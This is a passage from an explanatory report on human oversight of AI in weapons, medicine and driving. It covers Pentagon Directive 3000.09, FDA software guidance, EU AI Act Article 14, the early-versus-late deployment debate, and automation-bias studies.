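The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. If an operator can stop an attack before the damage becomes unacceptable, the weapon is "operator-supervised", but it still counts as autonomous. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to attack only the targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. A particular formation of tanks qualifies as a specific group, but "any tank of this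 model" does not.

Senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times, joined by the under secretary for research the first time and the one for acquisition the second. Among other things, they check that:

- the weapon will complete its attacks within the time and area that the commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator for further input;
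- testers have tried it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's attempts to defeat it;
- trained operators can readily understand its controls and switch its functions on and off;
- lawyers have reviewed it, and someone will monitor it for changes that could cause failures.

A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. This is stricter than combining the records of all software versions, but people could still disagree about which changes are substantial.

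The first item on the list shows that the directive falls well short of requiring a person to approve each attack. A commander could send a weapon to search ten square kilometres for half an hour and destroy any missile launcher it finds. The commander chooses the area, the period and the type of target, and the weapon selects the individual launchers. It is debatable whether that is an "appropriate" level of judgment, because the 2023 revision again left the phrase undefined, as the Arms Control Association pointed out.

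Semi-autonomous weapons do not need the senior review, and neither do some supervised weapons that defend bases, ships and vehicles by attacking objects, such as incoming missiles, rather than people. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Michael Horowitz, who led the 2023 revision, told Breaking Defense that the directive does not prohibit developing any particular weapon. The Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, which makes it hard to judge how well the review works, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

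In June 2026, a defence official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" when the military uses autonomous capabilities. That does not match the directive's text, which defines autonomous weapons by their ability to attack without further input and sets out how to approve them. The official may have meant that a person always decides to activate the weapon, which is a much weaker safeguard.

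In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised version of its targeting doctrine, which sets out how American forces choose what to attack, without announcing it. Bloomberg News reviewed the unpublished document, and NDTV carried its report. A new chapter on the future describes a move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and adds that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems. The document also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for clear ethical guidelines but does not supply them.

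The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This public assurance covers only current practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine's new chapter, which describes what may come.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, then gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that. According to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, this was the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and the removal of "unnecessary barriers", but also for reliable, controllable systems. Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the update would prevent friendly-fire incidents, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis.

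The deadline passed on 3 September. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new directive by early December, though it may have finished one without releasing it, as it did with the targeting doctrine. Meanwhile, it has started Project Agincourt. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes the project as a one-year sprint to bring the Pentagon's drone efforts under a single headquarters.

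Congress may settle part of the question. The Senate's draft of the annual defence bill would forbid the military from using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment". The draft repeats the directive's phrase and, as NOTUS noted, does not explain what that judgment would look like. In *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026) describe a provision meant to keep authority over lethal force with people. In October the Center for American Progress was still urging Congress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, to include robust safeguards in the bill.

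### The FDA's test for software that advises clinicians

In American medicine, a clinician's oversight can determine whether the FDA regulates a piece of software. According to an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter on Mondaq, software that advises clinicians is not a medical device under the 21st Century Cures Act if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or certain signals, must work with medical information, and must support a health professional's decisions. It must also let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

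The breast-screening software in the MASAI trial would fail the first condition because it analyses images. The dosing model would fail as long as it controls the pump directly, because it would be acting instead of advising. A similar model might well escape FDA regulation if it ran on a computer at the nurses' station, suggested a range of morphine doses, and showed the patient's weight, kidney function and the guideline it followed, because a doctor could work through those reasons and disagree.

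The FDA's 2022 guidance treated automation bias and time pressure as reasons to doubt that software was merely supporting a doctor's decision. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced that guidance without first asking for public comment. According to a law firm's account on Mondaq (2026), the new version removes the discussion of both factors, which widens the range of software that clinicians can use without FDA regulation.

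The FDA no longer automatically oversees software that supports urgent decisions, but it still oversees software that gives a single recommendation if, for example, the software predicts the risk of a heart attack or stroke within the next 24 hours. It now intends to leave alone some other software that gives a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate. The new guidance also advises developers to show the most relevant information first so that clinicians are not overloaded.

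The remaining test is whether a clinician could review the basis of a recommendation, so software can pass even if nobody does. A doctor in a busy emergency department may have 30 seconds for a check that takes three minutes. A learned model is also difficult to review, because a list of the inputs it used doesn't explain why they led to 4 millilitres an hour instead of 2.

Software that passes can reach patients without the FDA examining its evidence, because the law relies on a clinician to judge each recommendation. Removing the discussion of automation bias has therefore weakened a useful safeguard.

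### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts the duty on the developer first. Under Article 14, developers must design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must match the system's risks, its autonomy and its setting. As far as is appropriate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
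- remain aware of their own tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret that output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override or reverse it;
- stop the system safely, for instance with a stop button.

A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. European law mentions automation bias explicitly, while the FDA has removed the subject from its guidance. But making overseers aware of the bias does not eliminate it, and a company might be able to claim compliance just by showing them a training slide.

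Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each output. The main exception is remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd, where nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This rule has some exceptions for policing and border control.

The Act excludes military systems but covers many medical devices that contain AI. Aviation regulators have to work its requirements into their own rules. As adopted, the Act was to apply from 2 August 2026 to high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need safety approval, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, because the supporting standards were late. The later dates will probably apply, in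 which case Article 14 would not bind most high-risk systems until at least the end of 2027.

### What an overseer needs

An overseer can prevent harm only if they have enough time to act, the right information, the authority to overrule the machine and the skill to know when to do so. The three sets of rules cover these conditions unevenly.

| | Directive 3000.09 | FDA guidance on unregulated software | EU AI Act |
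|---|---|---|---|
| Time | No minimum | No minimum | No minimum |
| Information | Readily understandable controls and clear feedback on the system's status | The basis of each recommendation | The means to interpret outputs and notice abnormal behaviour |
| Authority | Clear procedures for switching functions on and off | The clinician makes the decision | The ability to override or stop the system |
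| Skill | Training, which the armed services must certify | The clinician's own qualifications | Competence and training, which the user's organisation must ensure |

None of them sets a minimum time, although the other three conditions are of little use without one. The omission is understandable, since a reasonable time for a cancer diagnosis would be far too long for an incoming missile. But a regulator could ask each applicant to state how long the overseer will have, and to show that trained people can do the job in that time.

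People can also be discouraged from using authority they formally have. A nurse may have the right to reject a dose, but if each rejection means filling in a form and explaining it to a manager, the nurse will probably reject fewer. An operator whose unit judges them by the number of targets they process faces similar pressure.

Skill matters because overseers can add more errors than they correct. Suppose an AI makes 100,000 decisions and gets 100 of them wrong. A clinician corrects 60 of those but also wrongly overrules one in every 1,000 correct decisions, which adds about 100 errors. The total rises from 100 to about 140. To reduce the total, the clinician would have to overrule fewer than about one in 1,700 correct decisions. If the AI got 5,000 decisions wrong, the same clinician would correct 3,000 and add only 95.

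Oversight is most useful when the AI is mediocre, and it becomes harder to justify by error counts as the AI improves. A defender of oversight can fairly reply that some errors matter more than others. A clinician who causes 100 trivial errors but prevents one fatal overdose has still been useful. The most dangerous errors may also be easier to spot because they look so strange, though this needs to be tested by experiment.

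Organisations also have to pay for these conditions. In October 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of the Pentagon's efforts on responsible AI. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the GAO's survey of officials on ten projects, including tools that identify targets. Six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment. Some of the projects were at an early stage, so monitoring may still be decided later.

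The office that helps staff apply the Pentagon's AI principles had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University told Military Times that service members need to know a system's limits and recognise when not to delegate a decision to it. The directive requires that kind of training, but an office with so few staff will struggle to help provide it.

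### Who takes the blame

If these conditions are missing, the overseer may prevent very little harm but still be blamed when it occurs. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argued that the nearest human operator, even one with little control over what happened, can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and so protect the technology and its makers.

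The Uber crash in Arizona is a good test of this argument. The test car's safety driver was looking at a phone shortly before the car hit the woman with the bicycle. Prosecutors decided in 2019 that Uber was not criminally liable. They charged the driver with negligent homicide, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment and received three years' probation. The driver, who was the only one convicted, had plainly failed at the job. But federal investigators also criticised Uber's safety management, including its poor supervision of drivers and its failure to deal with the complacency that comes from watching automation. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one and disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own software was driving.

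In a 2022 paper, Ben Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Green concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them, so the policies can make a flawed algorithm look acceptable. The FDA's exemption is open to the same criticism, because it excuses software from the agency's review partly on the promise of a clinician's review. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of AI lies with the operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself". That is sensible, but it leaves out the company that built the software and the officials who approved it.

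Defenders of oversight can accept most of this and still want a person in charge. Elish and Green describe what happens when organisations give people a job they cannot do, and one remedy is to change the job so that they can do it. Removing the operator might leave nobody to blame, rather than move the blame to the manufacturer. A commander who will personally answer for a weapon also has a strong reason to refuse one that nobody can explain. Horowitz told NOTUS that Congress could make a real difference by writing into law the central role of people in decisions about force.

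This answer works well for commanders, who can decide whether to use a weapon at all and have time to ask questions first, but much less well for an operator with seven seconds per missile or a nurse with 1,152 proposals. Holding the operator or nurse responsible for each decision does not give them more time, and the people who set staffing levels and bought the system have more power to prevent the next accident.

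Green's own proposal offers a way to tell the two situations apart. An agency that wants to rely on human oversight would first have to produce evidence that people can do the overseeing, and then submit its case to public review. The overseer would become another safeguard in the assurance case, credited only with the errors that people in that role have been shown to catch. Airports already collect evidence of this kind by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real luggage and recording whether screeners spot them. A hospital could insert wrong doses into the list that nurses approve and cancel them before they reach a patient. If nurses caught all of the first 30, the hospital could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than about one in ten errors of that kind. It would have to spread the tests thinly through ordinary shifts, because nurses who knew they were being tested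 would probably check more carefully than usual.

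## Whether to field AI early or wait for proof

A hospital that tests its nurses this way before switching on the AI pump will keep using its old pumps for some months longer, and the old pumps harm patients too. Some people conclude that AI should be used as soon as it does slightly better than what it replaces. Others would keep it out of any function where its failure could kill someone until it meets the standard required of every other component.

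### The cost of waiting

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) provides the best-known way to estimate the harm from delay. Users enter assumptions about how quickly people switch to driverless cars, how safe the cars are at first, how fast they improve, how much extra driving they cause, and whether ordinary cars get safer too. The model then estimates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. It doesn't predict any of the inputs.

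RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of their scenarios for the United States.

| | Early introduction | Late introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point, against the average human driver | 10% safer | About 90% safer |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

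In the early scenario, the cars also become 90% safer by 2035. Early introduction saved more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios that Kalra and Groves ran.

A rough version of the calculation estimates the lives saved each year by multiplying the deaths that would otherwise have occurred by the share of miles that driverless cars drive and by how much safer they are. If deaths would have stayed at 37,000 a year and use grows in a straight line, early introduction saves about 780,000 lives and late introduction about 400,000. Both totals are below RAND's, partly because this version assumes no growth in travel, but the ratio is nearly the same. Only about 50,000 of the 780,000 lives are saved in the first 15 years, while the cars are still improving. Almost all the benefit of starting early comes from having more good cars on the road after 2035. In this version, waiting saves just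 as many lives if the near-perfect car arrives within about six years, so the case for starting early depends on a long delay.

RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) goes further and suggests that even cars slightly worse than human drivers could save lives overall, if early use makes them improve faster. Kalra was more cautious about policy and thought the right time to introduce the cars was probably between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". RAND disclosed that Kalra's husband ran a driverless vehicle company and said this had not influenced the work.

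The military argument for fielding AI early is that the slower side loses. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* argues that American command staffs follow a 200-year-old model that is too slow for a war in which AI cuts decision times from days to minutes. In September 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set up Project Agincourt to prepare an Autonomous Warfare Command by 1 October 2027. According to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*, Hegseth thinks the lesson of the war in Ukraine is to adapt, not that any one type of drone wins wars.

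The project's leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, told industry in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance will determine which systems scale", as MeriTalk reported. They also promised not to declare systems "ready on paper". The Army already wants to field some systems faster, by the 2028 financial year, including autonomous artillery, combat vehicles and reconnaissance, according to the National Law Review.

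The best argument for fielding AI early is that an enemy keeps changing the conditions. If the other side changes its jamming every few weeks, a two-year certification will show that a drone works against jamming the enemy no longer uses. Meanwhile, some soldiers will die doing jobs that a machine could have done.

### The case for meeting the existing standard first

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer and chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American nonprofit, argues that speed is not an advantage in itself. In PBS's *The Hidden Dangers of AI in Modern Warfare* (2026), Khlaaf said that defence standards demand very high reliability because lives are at stake, and that a force gains nothing by using its missiles on civilians.

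Khlaaf and West (2025) make the fuller argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They start with Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found the study of technological risk during the Cold War. He thought that in a democracy, engineers should measure a risk and the public's representatives should decide whether to accept it. For nuclear power, he proposed that no one's risk of death should exceed about one in 10,000 a year, with a design target of one in 100 million. For 340 million Americans, the limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target three or four.

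Khlaaf and West object that AI companies now both measure the risk and decide how much is acceptable, and that they justify loose limits by pointing to a race with China. The nuclear engineers set strict limits even during a real arms race. Khlaaf and West see no reason to exempt AI from the limits that already apply to defence and other critical systems.

Khlaaf told PBS that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, was right about half the time on average and 30% of the time in some conditions. These figures may be out of date, because part of this came from an investigation two years earlier and models have improved quickly since. A more useful example is a targeting model that the Air Force believed was 90% accurate but was 25% accurate in practice, because a better model can have the same gap between test and use. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, Khlaaf added that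 militaries now chain several models together, each working from the last one's output. If five models are each right 95% of the time and their errors are independent, all five are right only 77% of the time.

Testing has not kept up either. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) points out that AI companies set most of their own safety standards for language models, and that the tests they use to decide whether a model is safe to sell don't cover the law of war.

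Missy Cummings, a former US Navy fighter pilot and now an engineering professor at George Mason University, has long made a similar case about transport. In 2016 Cummings told a Senate committee that driverless cars were not ready for widespread use, and called for evidence-based testing. In a 2023 article for *IEEE Spectrum*, after advising the federal road safety agency, Cummings argued that removing the driver doesn't remove human error, because the people who write the software make errors too. One example was a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, that ran into the back of an articulated bus in San Francisco that March because its software had wrongly predicted how the bus would move. Few human drivers would make that mistake, and every car in the fleet had the same software.

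Waymo's record since then has weakened the claim that robotaxis are unready, at least for Waymo's own cars in the cities where it operates. It has not weakened Cummings's point about unfamiliar errors.

### Better than what?

Kalra and Groves compare driverless cars with the average human driver. Khlaaf and West reject that comparison because AI fails differently and less predictably than people do, and they want to hold it to the same limits as other technical systems.

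Even people who accept the human baseline can disagree about what it is. Koopman and Widen note in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2024) that the death rate per mile on Pennsylvania's most dangerous type of road is about five times that on its safest. A company can therefore look much safer than average just by choosing safer roads.

Koopman and Widen also describe a "risk subsidy", in which one feature's safety benefit hides the risk added by another. Suppose the average car on the road, an older model, has 100 crashes over a given distance. A new car with automatic emergency braking has 80 with a human driver and 90 with a computer driver. The maker can truthfully advertise 10% fewer crashes than the average car, even though the computer driver crashes more than a human would in the same car. Koopman and Widen cite an analysis of one driver-assistance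 feature in which early users crashed an estimated 11% more with it on than off.

The fairest baseline for an AI system is probably the best alternative that people could have. For a flight control computer, that is a conventional computer that already meets the strictest level, so Khlaaf's standard is the right one. On the road, it is a person driving a modern car. People die on American roads at about Starr's upper limit, so a rule that barred every system below the airliner standard would preserve a very poor status quo.

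### Who bears the risk

The total number of lives saved doesn't show who benefits and who is harmed. Koopman and Widen quote the researcher Noah Goodall's example of driverless cars that kill 1,000 fewer car occupants but 100 more pedestrians. That saves 900 lives overall, but it makes passengers safer by exposing pedestrians to more risk without their consent. A European Commission report in 2020 recommended that no category of road user should face more risk than before, even if total harm falls.

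Koopman's objection to bootstrapping is that the first people exposed carry more of the risk. This applies more strongly to RAND's slightly worse car, which would actually be more dangerous in its first years. Starr estimated in 1969 that people accept about 1,000 times more risk from activities they choose, such as skiing, than from ones that others impose on them. By that estimate, a robotaxi's passenger, who chose the ride, would accept far more risk from the car than a cyclist beside it would.

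Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, proposes replacing the single total with minimum conditions. Among other things, a car must do no worse overall than comparable human-driven vehicles, avoid noticeably raising the risk to any identifiable group, and obey traffic law unless there is good reason not to. Failing any one condition rules a car out, however well it does on the others. This is stricter than Kalra and Groves's approach, but it doesn't require perfection, and a company can work out in advance what it must show.

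In war, the people put at risk by early AI may not benefit when it improves. On 6 July 2026, a Russian drone killed three civilians who were running for shelter in Zaporizhzhia, Ukraine. Moffett (2026), in *Faster, not wiser*, writes that its operators had no control over it. AI trained to find fuel canisters was guiding the drone towards a petrol station and miscalculated its path. A pedestrian put at risk by robotaxis in Phoenix may one day ride in a safer one, but the people of Zaporizhzhia don't benefit from better Russian drones. Supporters of military AI can reply that a more accurate weapon spares civilians on both sides. That would be a good answer if armies showed that the weapon was more accurate before using it near civilians.

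### Whether errors can be undone

Bloomfield and Rushby accept some learning by doing with new technology, as long as people can recover from the failures. They exclude systems whose failures are irreversible or have serious consequences for society. The morphine pump falls between these cases. An injection of naloxone will reverse an overdose if a nurse finds the patient soon enough, so learning from the pump's errors is acceptable only in a hospital with good breathing alarms.

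The decision to use AI can also be hard to reverse. A taxi company can take its cars off the road in an afternoon, but an army that has built units around autonomous vehicles, and retrained or released the people who used to do the work, may need years to go back. Project Agincourt's leaders say they will cut systems that perform badly, but it will be easier to drop a type of drone than to undo a reorganisation of the force.

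### Whether early use produces the learning

Kalra and Groves expected driverless cars to improve mainly by driving more miles. In their study, waiting did about as well as early introduction only if the cars could improve quickly without widespread use, which they considered implausible. Waymo's experience suggests that it is quite plausible. The company did learn on public roads, but its cars built up their good record in only 271 million miles, less than a hundredth of one per cent of the more than three trillion miles Americans drive each year. This weakens the case for selling mediocre cars to everyone and strengthens the case for small early fleets.

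People can learn from using AI only if somebody records what it did and finds out what happened. An American airstrike in Iraq killed a 20-year-old student, Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, in February 2024. A senior official said at the time that the strikes used AI targeting, and the military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi by mistake. But when *The Independent* and Airwars, which investigates civilian deaths, asked about the strike, a spokesperson said the military had "no way of knowing" whether AI was involved. Without a record of what the AI did, nobody can trace a death back to the model and fix the fault. Khlaaf told PBS that keeping such a record is trivial to engineer.

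The Brennan Center, an American law and policy institute, reports that the Pentagon has also sharply cut its central work on testing major weapons and assessing the risk to civilians. That makes Agincourt's promise to base decisions on evidence harder to keep. In exercises and combat, it is easy to see whether a weapon hits its intended target, but much harder to see whom else it hits. A rare fault could also go unnoticed, as in the pump trial. A weapon that attacks a protected target once in 500 strikes has a 90% chance of completing 50 practice strikes without doing so.

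### Why people tolerate fewer deaths from machines

In a 2018 survey that Koopman and Widen cite, Liu and colleagues asked 499 people how much traffic risk they would accept from human drivers and from driverless cars. The answers implied that a driverless car would have to be four to five times as safe as a human-driven one to be tolerable. To be broadly acceptable, its risk would have to be about a hundred times lower than today's traffic risk. Kalra and Groves's 10% improvement is far below both thresholds.

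Azim Shariff, Jean-François Bonnefon and Iyad Rahwan found in 2021 that most people believe they drive better than average, so a car that only beats the average driver seems to them less safe than driving themselves. Many of them are wrong about that, but there are other, sound reasons to be wary of such a car. Passengers can't influence what it does, one fault can affect a whole fleet, and it is often unclear who will be held responsible for a death. The pattern of deaths also matters. Koopman imagines driverless cars cutting American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, with every victim a child on a school crossing hit by a car running a red light. Hardly anyone would call that a success, and rejecting it would not be irrational.

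Public opinion on AI weapons seems even less favourable. The Progressive's *End the Use of AI in Warfare* (2026) cites a poll by the advocacy group Public Citizen in which three-quarters of respondents considered AI too unreliable for life-or-death military decisions, and only 21% of Americans supported developing and deploying AI-controlled weapons. The article is by a campaigner against military AI, and the wording of such questions can change the answers considerably.

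People often cite Cruise as proof that the public will not forgive a machine. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but still hit her. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and made the standard safety response of pulling over. She was still under the car, which dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries. Bloomfield and Rushby use the case to show how strange real accidents can be.

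The human driver who caused the accident fled. Three weeks later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country and recalled 950 cars. Its chief executive resigned in November 2023, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The case is weaker evidence of public intolerance than it looks. The department said it suspended Cruise because the cars were unsafe and because the company had misrepresented information about them. Officials said Cruise had not at first shown them the video of the dragging. Cruise disputed this, but later admitted in a settlement with federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report. Waymo, which also had crashes in San Francisco, kept its permits and expanded. Regulators may well forgive an early accident if the company is open about it.

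Kalra warned in 2017 that a backlash against one crash could halt the industry. In the rough calculation above, an early accident that set the process back by about 14 years would eliminate the advantage over waiting until 2040. Estimates of the lives saved by fielding AI early therefore have to account for public trust.

### The British test of tolerable risk

British safety law offers a way to accept imperfect machines while still requiring reasonable precautions. In 1949 the Court of Appeal, in a case about a miner killed by a collapsing roadway, held that an employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. The Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974 made this a general duty, and engineers call the standard ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

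The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, sorts risks into three bands. For members of the public, it suggests that a yearly risk of death above one in 10,000 is normally unacceptable whatever the benefit. Below one in a million, the risk is broadly acceptable. Between those limits, people may run the risk for its benefits, but only if those responsible have reduced it as far as is reasonably practicable.

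The AI pump that kills one patient in 20,000, or 100 among two million patients a year, falls in the middle band. Suppose a guard costs £10 million a year and would prevent 60 of those deaths. At about £2 million for each death prevented, a typical British figure, the guard is worth £120 million, so the hospitals must fit it. An independent sensor might cost £90 million and prevent another 15 deaths, worth £30 million. British officials have suggested that a safety measure should be required unless its cost exceeds its benefit by a factor of about two for low risks to the public, rising to ten for high ones. The sensor costs three times its benefit, so the hospitals would probably have to buy it too.

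The test constrains both camps. A company can't excuse a missing safeguard by showing that its AI outperforms the average nurse, and the regulator expects the company to start from recognised good practice, much as Khlaaf demands. But another year of testing is also a precaution with drawbacks. If the AI pump would prevent 20,000 serious dosing errors a year, those errors count against the delay.

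All of this requires an estimate of the risk, and there may be no reliable estimate for a learned component. It also requires a regulator with a duty to the people at risk. Bloomfield and Rushby say that anyone who calls a risk tolerable should specify who would tolerate it and under what circumstances. Civilians in another country's war have no such regulator. They depend on the law of war and on how carefully the attacker tested the weapon.

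## Whether people notice when the AI is wrong

If nurses caught half of the AI pump's fatal overdoses, they would save 50 of the 100 patients it would otherwise kill each year. Hospitals may well count on nurses to catch such errors when deciding which other safeguards to buy. Whether they should depends on how often people notice a machine's mistakes, which psychologists have studied for decades, first in cockpits and control rooms and more recently in hospitals.

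### Why a reliable machine makes people less watchful

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's wrong advice or to miss what the machine failed to flag. For example, a nurse might approve 4 millilitres an hour for a frail patient because the pump suggested it, or overlook slow breathing because no alarm has sounded. Complacency is the habit of checking less often or less carefully because the machine has been right so far. Deskilling, the loss of the ability to do a task unaided, usually takes longer. A nurse who has not worked out a dose for two years may check the pump's suggestion carefully and still not see that it is wrong.

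These problems all get worse when the machine is usually right, partly for sensible reasons. If one suggestion in 1,000 is wrong and each check takes 20 seconds, a nurse who catches every error spends about five and a half hours checking for each one found. A nurse who skips the checks saves that time, and on most shifts no harm follows. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, call the result "calibration debt". People rely on a system more after each good experience, and severe failures are too rare to correct that reliance. The paper argues this without measuring it, but the argument fits an older experiment.

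In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers perform two flying tasks by hand while an automatic system monitored the engines. The volunteers noticed about a third of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it alternated between high and low. Volunteers who had only the engines to watch caught nearly every failure. Complacency therefore depends on how busy people are, so a nurse with eight patients may miss failures that a less busy nurse would catch.

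### Why rarer errors may be harder to catch

Suppose an AI is wrong once in 1,000 cases and a reviewer catches half of its errors. In a million cases, the AI makes 1,000 errors and the reviewer misses 500. If the AI then improves to make a tenth as many errors, the reviewer might still catch half of them, or might become less watchful and catch a smaller share. The table below shows some possibilities, using guesses for the catch rates.

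| AI is wrong once in | Errors per million cases | Share the reviewer catches | Errors let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50% | 50 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 10% | 90 |
| 100,000 | 10 | 2% | 9.8 |

In this example, the better AI still leaves fewer errors in total, even though the reviewer is much worse. But an engineer who kept assuming the reviewer caught half the errors would expect 50 per million and get 90. If a reviewer who used to catch 90% of errors stops checking, the AI has to make a tenth as many errors to keep the total from rising.

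There is good evidence that people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures, much as baggage screeners look for weapons. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop searching sooner and want stronger evidence before they report something. Nobody knows how large this effect is when errors are much rarer. If one case in 100,000 contained an error, researchers would need three million cases to see 30 errors.

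### Wrong suggestions in radiology

In the best-known medical experiment, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists. Each read 50 mammograms and rated them on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI was suggesting a rating for each mammogram, but the researchers had prepared the suggestions. The first ten were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

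| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the misleading cases wrong. When the suggested rating was too high, the least experienced radiologists followed it much more than the others did.

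These figures do not isolate the harm from wrong advice. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the radiologists never worked without suggestions, so correct ones may have raised the figures in the middle column above what the radiologists would have achieved alone. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, adds that software in clinical use errs far less often than 12 times in 40, and that nobody's treatment depended on the study's readings. Radiologists would probably be less watchful if errors were rarer, but probably more careful with real patients.

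A hospital could easily overlook the problem in its own statistics. If the software were wrong in 1% of cases, the least experienced group's overall accuracy would drop only from 79.7% to 79.1%.

In a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) in 20 scans, once with AI and once without. When the AI wrongly marked an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 7 of 30 readings, compared with 19 of 30 when they read the same scans without AI. The most experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without AI. Unlike in the mammography experiment, experience seems to have protected these readers completely, but 30 readings are too few to be sure.

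In both of these experiments the AI suggested something false, but it may matter more when the AI fails to flag a problem. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 mammograms with and without AI while a device tracked their eyes. Of the cancers that the AI missed, the readers found 71% without the AI and 39% with it. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, they also looked at those cancers less often and for less time when they used the AI.

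Readers may still find more cancers overall with the software than without it. If an AI misses 10 cancers in 100, unaided readers would find about seven of those ten, and readers with the AI about four. For a net gain, the AI has to help readers find more than three extra cancers among the other 90. The MASAI trial, where sensitivity rose by almost seven percentage points, suggests that good software can do that. But the women whose cancers the software misses may be worse off than they would have been without it.

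### Faulty advice from a language model

A radiologist can inspect the part of an image that an AI has marked, whereas a language model gives its conclusion in confident prose. In the summer of 2025, Qazi and colleagues ran a randomised trial of how doctors handle such advice (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half got the model's advice unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six answers.

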